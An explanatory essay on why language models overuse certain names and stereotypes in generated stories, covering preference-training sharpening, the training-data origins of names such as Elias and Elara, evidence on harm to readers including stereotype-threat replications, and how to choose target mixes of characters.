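The smallest group loses the largest fraction of its share. At the fourth power, the second group keeps about a fifth of its original share, while the third keeps less than a hundredth.

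The researchers generated both the Indian stories and the biographies of invented experts at temperature 1, so a low temperature setting can't have caused the patterns in them. The probabilities must have been lopsided before the software drew from them. Comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that much of the lopsidedness arises in post-training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers to each. The version without post-training gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question, and the post-trained version gave 3.58. These were factual questions, though, so some of the lost variety may have been wrong answers.

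In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 each invent 100 customers for a coffee machine. The base version's customers varied widely in name and ethnicity, and some were Black or Ashkenazi Jewish. The chat version repeatedly used Emily and Samantha as first names and Jones and Wang as surnames. Its customers were mostly White or Asian, with some Latinos, and all were between 28 and 35 years old.

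About 80% of the base version's customers were men, while nearly all of the chat version's were women. The chat version therefore didn't simply exaggerate the base version's patterns. Sharpening the base version's gender shares by raising them to a power would have kept men in the majority, because it doesn't change which share is larger.

### Preference training

Preference training can both sharpen a model's probabilities and change their order. Raters compare replies, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward function r(x, y), which predicts how highly people would rate reply y to prompt x. They then train the model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The goal is to maximise:

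average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the original model, π is the model in training, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their probabilities are. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. When the penalty is weak, small preferences have a large effect. If the penalty weight β is 0.1 and raters favour one of two otherwise identical replies by 0.2 points, its odds rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. If the original model used two names equally often, the favoured name would end up at 88% and the other at 12%.

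Raters might not need any preference between ethnic groups for this to happen. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to favour text that is familiar and easy to process. They therefore split the reward into a reply's real quality and a bonus for being typical, measured by its probability in the original model:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y|x)

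The number α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Putting this reward into the solution above gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good replies, so it drops out. This leaves the original probability raised to a power greater than 1, as with a low temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2 and shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is three times β, the power is 4.

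To check whether raters have this preference, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public dataset. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to compute the probabilities.

This supports the direction of the argument but not the size of the effect. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and a more predictable reply may simply be better written. Correctness is also a poor measure of a story's quality. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the entire reply, so 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula.

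Replacing human raters with models might not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models acting as judges preferred text they could easily predict, whoever wrote it.

The formula sharpens the probabilities of whole replies, and this can have a surprising effect on names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can write eight stories:

| Main character | Stories | Probability of each | Total share | Share after squaring |
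| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | 6 | 10% | 60% | 38% |
| Maria | 1 | 30% | 30% | 56% |
| Ahmed | 1 | 10% | 10% | 6% |

John starts with twice Maria's share but falls behind her because his stories vary more. A preference for typical text can therefore make a minority name more common if the model has one standard story about that character. The reversal among the customers in Llama 2's text could have a similar cause, or raters may have preferred replies about women.

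Real training can also stop short of the ideal solution. Mohammadi gives the example of a model that tries two names for a chatbot, one rated 1.0 and the other 0.4. In a simplified calculation, the probability of the higher-rated name rises from 50% to 73% after one update and 83% after two. The model may then never try a third name that raters would have scored 1.5. A name can therefore become the favourite partly because the model happened to try it early.

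### Biases from raters and examples

*BA-DPO* (2026) tests whether preference training can create a bias over names in a model that had none. The researchers started from a model that signed its replies with names from each group equally often, and simulated 60 raters with built-in preferences. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward function. The trained models took up the raters' bias. This shows that preference training can create such a bias, but not that real raters prefer particular ethnic names. The researchers know of no public preference data that both identify the raters and include replies with markers of race or gender, so outsiders would find it hard to measure real raters' preferences.

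Preference ratings aren't the only part of post-training that narrows a model's output. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They measured the total variation distance between the target and the actual answers, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Always answering A in this example would give 0.3. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the average distance over five such tasks rose at every stage:

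| Stage of training | Average distance from target |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training only | 0.236 |
| After example answers | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

A Mistral model went from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developer says it was post-trained on example answers, without preference ratings. Typicality bias among raters therefore can't be the full explanation.

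The choice of example answers also affects when variety falls. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of OLMo 3 through the same stages. When the example answers came from only two other models, variety fell most during training on those answers. With broader examples, it fell most later, during preference training. A fall isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that answers can be more varied than the target calls for, depending on the model and dataset.

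### Tracing Elias and the lighthouse

Sharpening explains why one name can displace the others, but not why that name is Elias. Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in training data. They started with the 20,000 stories that Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model wrote in response to minimal prompts.

A smaller model extracted the names, places and professions from the stories. The researchers kept the words that at least two of the four models had used, then ran a statistical test for the point at which word frequency drops off. This left 11 words, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them:

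- three names: Elias, Mara and Elara
- seven professions: keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor
- one place: lighthouse

They then compared how often these words appear in the stories and in possible sources. For published fiction, they used 2,700 contemporary novels. For training data, they used OLMo 3's public training data and trained a classifier to separate fiction from other text. The table gives some of the results in uses per million words.

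| Word | Novels | Fiction in web data | Stories in post-training data | Stories by all four models | Stories by OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 | 1,959 |

The rates in novels and web text were far below the models' rates. Amateur stories from a Reddit writing forum had similarly low rates, so imitation of hobby writers doesn't explain the pattern. The names were more common in OLMo's post-training stories, but only 3,053 of 78,958 (about 4%) contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

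Sharpening fits OLMo's names surprisingly well. In the post-training stories, Elara was about 2.0 times as common as Elias, and Elias was 2.4 times as common as Mara. In OLMo's own stories, the ratios were 7.4 and 10.5, close to the roughly 6.9 and 11.0 produced by raising the training ratios to the power of 2.7. With only three names, this could be luck, and the same rule fails for other words. "Mayor" was almost three times as common as "lighthouse" in the training stories, but "lighthouse" was seven times as common as "mayor" in OLMo's output.

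Hamilton and Mimno speculate that safety training may explain the rest, but they did not test this. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about characters from Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some contain adult content. If training discourages copyrighted characters and adult content, a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper is one of the safer options left.

The prompts may be a simpler explanation. A request for a story about a cartoon character specifies who should appear in it, but "Write a story" doesn't. The fairest comparison would be with training stories written for equally unspecific prompts, and lighthouses may be much more common in those. The study doesn't report them separately. Researchers could test both explanations on OLMo, for example by repeating its post-training without the 3,053 stories.

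OLMo's data also can't show where the names in the other models' stories came from, because each model uses a different name most often. Elias appears 10,752 times per million words in Gemini's stories but 9 times in Claude's. Mara appears mostly in GPT's stories and Elara mostly in OLMo's. Hamilton and Mimno think all the developers probably used similar preference data, but only the Allen Institute's data were open to inspection.

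The names may also pass from one model to another. About three quarters of OLMo's post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so models presumably wrote many of them. The names also circulate on the web. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* describes how the character has spread to self-published books on Amazon, to YouTube and to fake news sites. Developers who collect web text for future models will probably pick up more text that contains his name.

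### Does the winner take all?

Seth and colleagues found that the stories GPT-4 generated about India overwhelmingly featured Hindus and higher castes. They propose that a group only slightly more common in the training data can become almost totally dominant in the output. They call this a conjecture, since they could not inspect GPT-4's training data. Their main argument is that a great deal of digital text exists by and about Indian Muslims, so their near-absence from the stories must come from the algorithm. But the existence of such text doesn't establish its share, and the relevant measure is how often Muslim families appear in text about, say, weddings in Rajasthan.

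Suppose that Hindus and Muslims appeared in the relevant text in proportion to their shares of the population, 80% and 14%. Leaving other religions aside, raising those shares to the power of 3 and rescaling them to total 100% would reduce the Muslim share to about 0.5%. Moderate sharpening could therefore produce the near-absence that the researchers found, but only because Hindus would start with a large lead. At the same power, a lead of 55% to 45% would grow only to 65% to 35%. Reaching 95% would take a power of about 15.

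Caste is harder to explain this way. General Castes are a minority of the population, so sharpening the population shares would favour Other Backward Classes, the largest category. Sharpening explains the size of a lead, but General Castes must already have led in the training text or been favoured by post-training.

Jang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can turn a small lead into dominance. They gave GPT-4o explicit target probabilities at temperature 1 and made 200 requests for each target. With a target of 70% for A and 30% for B, it answered A every time. When they swapped the two numbers, its answer switched to B. With 50%, 30% and 20%, it chose the first option 98% of the time. Even when two options had 50% each, it always chose the same one.

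The model still had information about the other options, because it could describe the 70/30 split accurately when asked for the whole distribution. In some tests it favored one option so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI's maximum is 2.

This makes the conjecture much more plausible, but it doesn't test the Indian stories. A percentage stated in a prompt differs from a frequency learned from billions of documents. The task also requires a single choice, while a 500-word story can reveal a family's religion through many details.

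Models don't always over-represent the largest group. White workers are the largest group in many American occupations, yet the models that wrote worker profiles under-represented them. Researchers could test the conjecture properly with an open model by counting castes and religions in its training text about Indian ceremonies, then generating the same stories before and after post-training. If the proportions in the stories differed greatly from those in the training text only after post-training, that would support Seth and colleagues' view that more diverse training text may not be enough.

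### Frequent names and majority names

The patterns in model-written stories probably have different causes, even when they look alike in a count of names.

| Pattern | Likely causes | What remains unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John and Sarah dominate the 2023 stories | Common names in the training text, enlarged by post-training | How common the names were in those models' data |
| Maria needs help in Spanish class | Stereotypes in the training text, and perhaps the word "American" in the prompts | How much each contributes |
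| Every software developer is Marcus Chen | Sharpening of a real link between Asian Americans and the job | Why a group with 36% of the jobs gets all the characters |
| Elara and Elias fill the stories | A small number of post-training stories | Why these stories outweigh thousands of others |
| Portraits of Black women praise their resilience | Familiar phrases in the training text, and possibly efforts to avoid insults | Whether raters rewarded such phrases |

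Mode collapse can make a model repeat a majority name, a minority name or, as the Elara row shows, a name that hardly anyone has.

The prompt also affects how often models repeat names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models five pictograms for each story, either as an image or as a list of words. Four of the five model families tested both ways repeated names less with the image. The researchers suggest that an image gives the model more concrete details to build on. Letting a model reason before writing did not reduce the repetition.

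These differences affect how researchers should interpret a change in the numbers. If a few thousand documents can make one name the most common in a model's writing, replacing them could change the ethnic mix of its characters without changing its stereotypes. For example, when the name Elena Vasquez largely disappeared from Claude's expert biographies, a count of Hispanic-sounding surnames would also have fallen.

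## What is known about harm to people

The conclusion that models harm pupils named Maria by repeatedly casting Maria as the struggling student combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence. Showing that the text contains a pattern requires counting names, roles and words. Showing that the pattern affects readers, or people who write with a model's help, requires experiments on people. Showing that a group's standing in society suffers requires evidence of how others think of its members and treat them, probably over years.

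The evidence for the patterns is strong, but most researchers who collected the stories didn't test how they affect readers. The UK participants who rated stereotypes for StereoTales judged which associations are harmful, but their ratings don't measure whether the associations affected them.

### From a name to a test score

Shieh and colleagues argue that the names in their American stories can trigger stereotype threat in readers. Stereotype threat is the pressure of possibly confirming a negative stereotype about one's own group, and it is supposed to lower performance on tests.

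They argue that psychologists have activated stereotypes by showing people lists of words, and that generated stories can have similar effects because they contain similar words. They add that readers don't need to notice the cue, and that the effect may even be stronger when they don't.

The similarity is loose. The list they give as an example for race has 12 words, including "Tokyo", "wok" and "chopsticks". Only "Chang" and "Wong" are names, and both are surnames, whereas most characters in the stories have only a first name. A list like this also repeats the same cue many times, while a reader of one story sees only one character named Maria. Shieh and colleagues did not show the stories to readers to test whether the effect occurs.

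### The original experiments

The idea of stereotype threat comes from *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans* (Steele and Aronson, 1995). Steele and Aronson gave 114 Black and White Stanford students a very hard verbal test. They told some students that it measured their verbal ability, and others that it was for studying how people solve problems. They gave a third group the second description and also encouraged them to treat the test as a challenge.

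Black students scored lower when they believed the test measured ability. The theory predicts that the test's description matters more for Black students than for White students, but that difference was not statistically significant (p < 0.19). It came closer to significance when the challenge group was left out (p < 0.08).

A second experiment, with 40 women, did show a significant difference. Black women who believed the test measured ability finished an average of 12.4 questions, compared with 18.5 for other Black women and about 21 for White women in either condition. Each average comes from only ten people. In a fourth experiment, bringing the stereotype to mind lowered Black students' scores even when they were told the test didn't measure ability. Of these experiments, the fourth is the closest to the effect a name in a story might have.

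Steele and Aronson adjusted the scores for students' earlier results on the SAT, a college admission test, so their results are easy to misread. White students' average SAT score was 40 points higher than Black students' in the first experiment and 52 points higher in the second. When Black and White students did equally well after this adjustment, the raw gap between them was still about as large as their SAT scores would predict.

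### What happened in larger studies

Researchers later applied the theory to many other groups, especially women taking maths tests. They usually report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, the average effect on women's maths scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.48. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which can inflate these averages.

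A 2005 experiment found a large effect among 45 women (d = −0.82, 95% confidence interval −1.45 to −0.18). Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated it eight times with 1,502 participants, 822 of them women, and found an effect among women of −0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.14). The two results are hard to reconcile because their confidence intervals don't overlap.

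A Dutch study of 2,064 pupils aged 13 and 14, *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (2019), also found no effect among girls. The researchers chose fairly high-achieving classes, referred explicitly to the stereotype, and tested girls in the same room as boys, all of which should have made an effect more likely. Girls who cared more about maths, or felt more anxious about it, weren't affected either.

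Inglis and O'Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, also found no evidence that a subtler cue, asking about gender before a UK maths competition instead of after it, lowered girls' scores. A question about one's own gender is arguably a more direct cue than the name of a fictional character.

There is less evidence on race, though it matters more for names like Jamal. In *The effect of stereotypes on black college test scores*, Alston, Darity and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier procedure at a historically Black university. They varied whether they drew attention to the stereotype and whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a White man, and found no effect on scores. Students there may feel less threatened than Black students at Stanford, who are a minority on campus, so this result doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere.

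A much larger test could settle the question. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* plans to recruit about 2,700 Black students at 27 US sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering stereotype threat. It doesn't appear to have published results yet. Until then, the best overall estimate may be that the effects are between negligible and small, based on the 2019 meta-analysis described in *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (Dolan, 2019).

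### The defence of stereotype threat

Mary Murphy, a psychologist who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, rejects the conclusion that the theory has failed. In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy (2026) distinguishes the experience of threat from its possible results. A woman can worry that others will think she is bad at maths and still do well on a maths test. Murphy also cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effect on women's maths scores has weakened over time while the effects for race persist.

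One critic replied that the original definition required people to confirm the stereotype, and that Murphy is therefore defending a different idea under the same name. Steele and Aronson's text mostly supports her on this point, since they describe the threat as the possibility of being judged by a stereotype as well as of fulfilling it. But this doesn't support the claim about test scores.

Even Murphy's version gives little reason to think that a generated story lowers anyone's performance. She says scores fall only when people are worried about being judged by a stereotype, the test has serious consequences for them, and it is hard enough to push the limits of their ability. Reading a story about Maria involves no test. The case for harm would be stronger if the story were a reading passage in a difficult exam, and an experiment could check whether such a passage lowers scores.

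Research on other media offers more support. Appel and Weber combined studies of advertising, news and entertainment and concluded that negative stereotypes impair members of the groups they target. But small studies may be a problem here too. Their separate analysis of people outside those groups covered 12 studies with 589 participants in total, an average of about 49 per study.

Shieh and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that the stories contain a pattern, but without a reliable effect on performance, it does not show that they impair readers' thinking. The stories might still make a pupil named Maria feel embarrassed or out of place, but establishing this would require different evidence.

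### Stereotyped errors in image search

The most careful experiments on such reactions concern gender and images. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), participants saw photo search results with deliberate errors. For example, a search for "oven" might return pictures of women with no oven in them.

To find out which errors were stereotypes, the researchers first asked 80 Americans about 80 objects. For just 13 of the objects, more than half of those asked linked the object to men or women. Nobody linked keyboards to either, although earlier research had treated their association with men as a stereotype.

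In the main experiment, 600 people saw an error that fitted a stereotype (an oven with women), contradicted it (an oven with men) or was neutral (a bowl with women). Wang and colleagues then measured participants' beliefs and attitudes about women and had them label and caption photos. They found no significant differences between the groups after correcting for the number of comparisons. If the three groups were equal in size, the experiment would usually have missed an effect smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, so the result rules out large immediate effects but not small ones.

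People nevertheless described the stereotyped errors as harmful. In one further experiment, 100 people rated how harmful they personally found different errors, on a scale from 0 to 9. In another, 300 people used the same scale to rate feelings such as being upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table shows how much higher both groups rated the errors that fitted a stereotype.

| Compared with | Participants | Women | Men |
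| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral errors | 100 | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Errors that contradict a stereotype | 100 | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Neutral errors | 300 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Errors that contradict a stereotype | 300 | 0.25 | −0.34 |

The last row shows that men found errors that contradicted a stereotype more upsetting than errors that fitted one. The difference came mainly from errors involving things people wear, such as lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that threatened masculinity or hostility to transgender people may explain it and that, if so, developers should give these reactions less weight.

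These ratings are evidence of a reaction, but the first experiment's direct question about harm may also measure disapproval. Someone can give an error a 6 because she objects to the stereotype, even if it didn't upset her. The second experiment's questions about feelings are less prone to this problem. The experiments covered only gender, and most participants were White. They suggest that readers of generated stories might dislike a stereotype without changing their beliefs about the group, but nobody has shown this for ethnic names.

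There is some earlier evidence that skewed output changes beliefs. Wang and colleagues cite studies of image search in which people shown too few women in an occupation slightly lowered their estimates of how many women work in it. These studies are closer to the omission of minority names than the oven experiment is, because they concern how often a group appears.

### Writing with a Western-leaning assistant

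A model can also affect people by changing what they write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to do four short writing tasks in English. Participants described their favourite food, their favourite celebrity and how they celebrate a favourite holiday, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

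The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to see suggestions from GPT-4o, which appeared in grey when a participant paused. Participants could accept a suggestion with one key or keep typing. To discourage rushing, the software made them type at least one character before it showed another suggestion.

The suggestions saved both groups time, but saved Americans more. They also made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. The change went beyond the choice of foods or celebrities. Indians who used the suggestions also described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would.

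This experiment is much better evidence of an effect on people than a count of names, because the researchers randomly assigned who got suggestions and compared the resulting texts. But the groups were small (only 24 Indians wrote without suggestions), and no group used a model that made Indian-style suggestions. Any autocomplete might make writing more generic, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a Western slant from the effect of autocomplete.

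Agarwal and colleagues' study also doesn't show whether the writers' tastes or views changed. Someone doing a paid task might accept the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone" to save time and still prefer Shah Rukh Khan. But readers would see only the text, and if many people accept such suggestions, there will be less writing in which Indians describe Indian life in their own way. The paper also cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated model moved people's views towards the model's.

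### When the targets of a stereotype test the model

The strongest psychological reactions come from a study in which people deliberately made chatbots insult their own group. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea spent 45 minutes red-teaming, or trying to make a model produce harmful output so that developers can fix it. The study concerns a stereotype about education rather than ethnicity, since many South Koreans see people from universities outside Seoul as less able.

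The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many of their prompts drew on discrimination they had experienced or feared, such as in a job interview or on a blind date. In 17 cases, the chatbot added a stereotype that the participant hadn't supplied.

Participants completed questionnaires before and after the task:

| Measure | Change | Size (Cohen's d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
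| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

Five of the 20 participants reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and hopelessness about the future. Some took the output for public opinion. One felt that society as a whole was talking to her through the chatbot, which had learned from society's data.

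Most participants were nevertheless glad to have taken part. Fourteen said the session was too short, and many felt proud of their skill and of helping to protect others like them. They also said they had become more critical of chatbots' answers. When the model refused, a participant could feel comforted that it had defended the group but disappointed at having failed the task.

These effect sizes aren't comparable with the much smaller ones from the replications. Kim and colleagues divided the average change by how much the changes varied between participants, whereas the replications divided a difference between groups by the spread of test scores. The study also had no control group. Some of the distress may have come from the effort of the task or from recalling painful memories, and someone outside the insulted group might also feel upset when trying to provoke the same insults. The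 fall in participants' regard for their own group was only just significant (p = 0.049) and would not be significant after correcting for testing several outcomes.

We can therefore learn little from the study about someone who asks for a story and happens to get a stereotype. It is more useful to companies that want affected people to test their products. Kim and colleagues excluded applicants with signs of trauma, watched for distress during the session, and offered a meditation break and counselling. They recommend that companies also pay participants for their expertise, teach them beforehand how models produce biased text, and count good replies as achievements, so that participants don't succeed only when a model insults them.

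### A group's standing

No study has shown that model-written stories lower an ethnic group's standing. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged others more stereotypically after using a biased AI system, which is a plausible first step toward that harm. But a group's standing depends on many people's attitudes and behaviour over a long time, and a change that fades within an hour wouldn't affect it much.

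Research on other media suggests that the effect on prejudice depends on how a group is portrayed. *Meta-Analysis on Mediated Contact and Prejudice* combines 79 results from 21,857 people who encountered members of another group through media. Negative portrayals went with more prejudice (a correlation of 0.31) and positive ones with less (−0.23). Negative portrayals could account for about 10% of the differences in prejudice and positive ones for about 5% (the squares of the correlations). The effects were stronger in experiments than in surveys, so they may be weaker in everyday life.

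The amount of media people consume seems to matter less than how minorities are portrayed. Simons, Jaspers and van Tubergen (2026), in *Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities*, found no significant relation between overall consumption and the majority's attitudes. The link with favourable portrayals depended on who evaluated the portrayals. If the same holds for generated text, how models describe Maria may matter more than how many stories people read. But a story in which Maria is likeable and needs help with her Spanish is hard to classify as positive or negative, and neither analysis shows how it would affect attitudes.

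### Does harm have to be measurable?

One response is that a group can be wronged even if nobody's beliefs, feelings or test scores change. Blodgett and colleagues treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, and people often make everyday moral judgements on the same basis. If a town hall displayed portraits of every former mayor except the only Black one, the omission would be disrespectful even if no visitor thought less of him and he never found out.

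The analogy isn't perfect, because nobody decided that Maria should struggle in Spanish the way somebody decided to leave out the portrait. A language model may not be capable of disrespect, but its developer can be responsible for knowingly leaving such a pattern in place, much as the town hall would be if the portrait had been lost by accident and nobody replaced it.

The main objection to defining the pattern in the text as the harm itself is that the claim is hard to test, because no result from readers could count against it. Developers also cannot use this definition to tell which of many stereotypes is worst, or whether replacing one pattern with another has helped anyone.

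Researchers still need moral judgement when they measure people's reactions. Men in the image experiments reported being upset by lipstick on other men, and Wang and colleagues conclude that harm "cannot be the sole guide" to what developers should fix. But their explanation for these reactions came from an exploratory analysis, and they didn't measure participants' views of transgender people. If researchers can discount any reaction they consider prejudiced, they should say in advance how they will identify such reactions.

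The moral argument also establishes less than its supporters sometimes claim. Someone can argue that a pattern is disrespectful without testing readers, just as one can call a law unfair without measuring its effects. But the claim that the pattern strengthens a social hierarchy, or makes pupils do worse at school, is a prediction about effects on people, so it needs evidence even if the pattern is wrong in itself.

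The evidence for such effects is weak, but Wang and colleagues think they may be too gradual and widespread for a short experiment to detect. An experiment with two equal groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. For an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, that is roughly 39,000 per group, far more than in any of these studies. Tiny effects could add up over years of reading, or readers could get used to the pattern and stop reacting. A school system could test this by randomly assigning classes to reading exercises with different casts for a year, then comparing pupils' sense of belonging and their attitudes towards one another.

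## Changing the output, and what it should be changed to

A school system that wanted a different mix of characters in its reading exercises would first have to decide who should appear in them. Anyone who says a model writes about too many Johns has some idea of how many would be right, and researchers who try to correct models disagree on the number.

### Four possible targets

Suppose a model writes 100 stories, each about one nurse, set in an invented country with four ethnic groups, of which A is the majority. Hospitals recruited many nurses from group C, while nursing schools long kept out members of group B. The table shows the number of nurses from each group under four rules. The last rule gives B twice its share of the population to make up for the exclusion, then divides the remaining stories among the other groups in proportion to their size.

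| Rule (invented figures) | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the national population | 60 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Match the country's nurses | 50 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Deliberate correction | 45 | 40 | 12 | 3 |

A model could follow one rule perfectly and still fail badly by another. If the ethnic makeup of the model's 100 nurses matched that of the country's nurses, 35 of them would have to change group to give every group an equal share.

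Matching the national population is easy to explain and needs no data about occupations. But the stories would have 16 nurses from group C where a hospital visitor would expect 35. Any one reader would also rarely see members of small groups. A pupil who reads five of the stories has an 82% chance of never meeting a nurse from group D (0.96^5 ≈ 0.82).

Matching characters to the ethnic makeup of an occupation's workforce makes the stories realistic, but it also reproduces the results of past exclusion. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) argue that real-world figures matter in applications such as medical diagnosis, but that copying them can reinforce existing inequities, so the target should depend on the application.

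Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, chose equal shares to make under-represented groups visible and counteract stereotypes. Equal shares are a more natural target for gender than for ethnicity. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), for instance, suggests that one could argue for an equal split between men and women in sitcom plots. With ethnicity, the shares depend on how the researcher defines the groups. Dimgba and colleagues use four groups, one of which combines people of Middle Eastern, Asian and Pacific Islander descent, so together these people get a quarter of the stories. Splitting that group into two would raise their combined share to 40%, because each of the five groups would then get 20%.

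Deliberate correction can address a particular wrong, but someone has to decide how large the correction should be and when it should end. It can also disadvantage other minorities. Groups C and D both get fewer nurses under this rule than under any other in the table, although neither had anything to do with excluding group B.

The right mix of groups depends on what the text is for. A training exercise for hospital managers should probably reflect the actual workforce. Equal shares make more sense for a set of twelve school readers, because proportional shares would leave out group D more than half the time.

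### Correct shares and unequal roles

Now suppose each of the 100 stories has an experienced nurse and a trainee who makes a mistake. The model matches each group's share of the country's nurses exactly, so 100 of the 200 characters belong to group A. Of these, 90 are experienced nurses and 10 are trainees. The other three groups together supply 10 experienced nurses and 90 trainees. A count of names would show no skew, but the subordination ratio would be about 0.11 for group A and 9 for the other three groups combined.

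A target therefore has to apply to each role separately. This raises the argument about realism again, because senior nurses in the real country may come mostly from group A. If they do, a model that matches the real makeup of both ranks will also reproduce the hierarchy.

Combinations of traits raise a similar problem. Half the nurses could be women and a quarter could come from each group, even if every nurse from group C were a woman and every nurse from group B were a man. One prompt in *Who Should Be Generated?* requires the story to state the protagonist's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, so these combinations can be counted, though the requirement also makes the story rather odd.

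### Asking for variety

The cheapest remedy is to change the request. In the Indian study, Seth and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo the stories it had already written and asked for "another" story or for "a different" one. The results for birth stories varied by state:

| State | General Castes after "another" | General Castes after "a different" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rajasthan | Under-represented | Close to their population share |
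| Odisha | Under-represented | Over-represented |
| Tamil Nadu | Over-represented, but less than before | Over-represented |
| Uttar Pradesh | Over-represented, but less than before | Over-represented |

In Uttar Pradesh, General Castes were still overrepresented by as much as 43 percentage points relative to their population share with these requests, compared with 54 points with the plain prompt. In Rajasthan and Odisha, General Castes went from overrepresented to underrepresented when the request used "another".

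Religion changed less. Hindus remained heavily over-represented in every state except Odisha, where the requests produced more stories about tribal rituals but few about Muslims. Many of these stories counted as representing tribal people but called them or their customs "tribal" without naming a tribe or saying much about them.

The prompts behind the caste results told the model to mention the main participants' caste where relevant, but no prompt asked it to vary their caste or religion. It could therefore meet a request for variety by changing only the plot. The study shows that a general request for variety is unreliable, but not that GPT-4 Turbo would fail to follow a request for couples from different castes. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that naming a group ensures its inclusion, but they want minorities to appear without users having to ask. The significance tests for these stories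 are less reliable than those for the plain prompts because the model's input included its earlier stories, so the 100 results in each set weren't independent.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested fairness instructions on the 23 models in StereoTales, their study of stereotypes in free writing. One instruction asked for a story "with a focus on fairness and objectivity". Another told the model to make the story unbiased and not to "propagate or rely on stereotypes". They counted the associations that appeared in at least two models and, separately, those that human raters had judged harmful.

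| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| No stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

An instruction forbidding stereotypes reduced total associations by 17% and harmful associations by 14%, though the second reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction also seems to have replaced some stereotypes with others, since 30 harmful associations appeared only without it and 17 appeared only with it.

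The paper's main text describes the fairness instruction as encouraging "diverse and inclusive characters", but the wording in the appendix doesn't mention diversity. The instruction's failure therefore doesn't show that asking for inclusive characters is useless.

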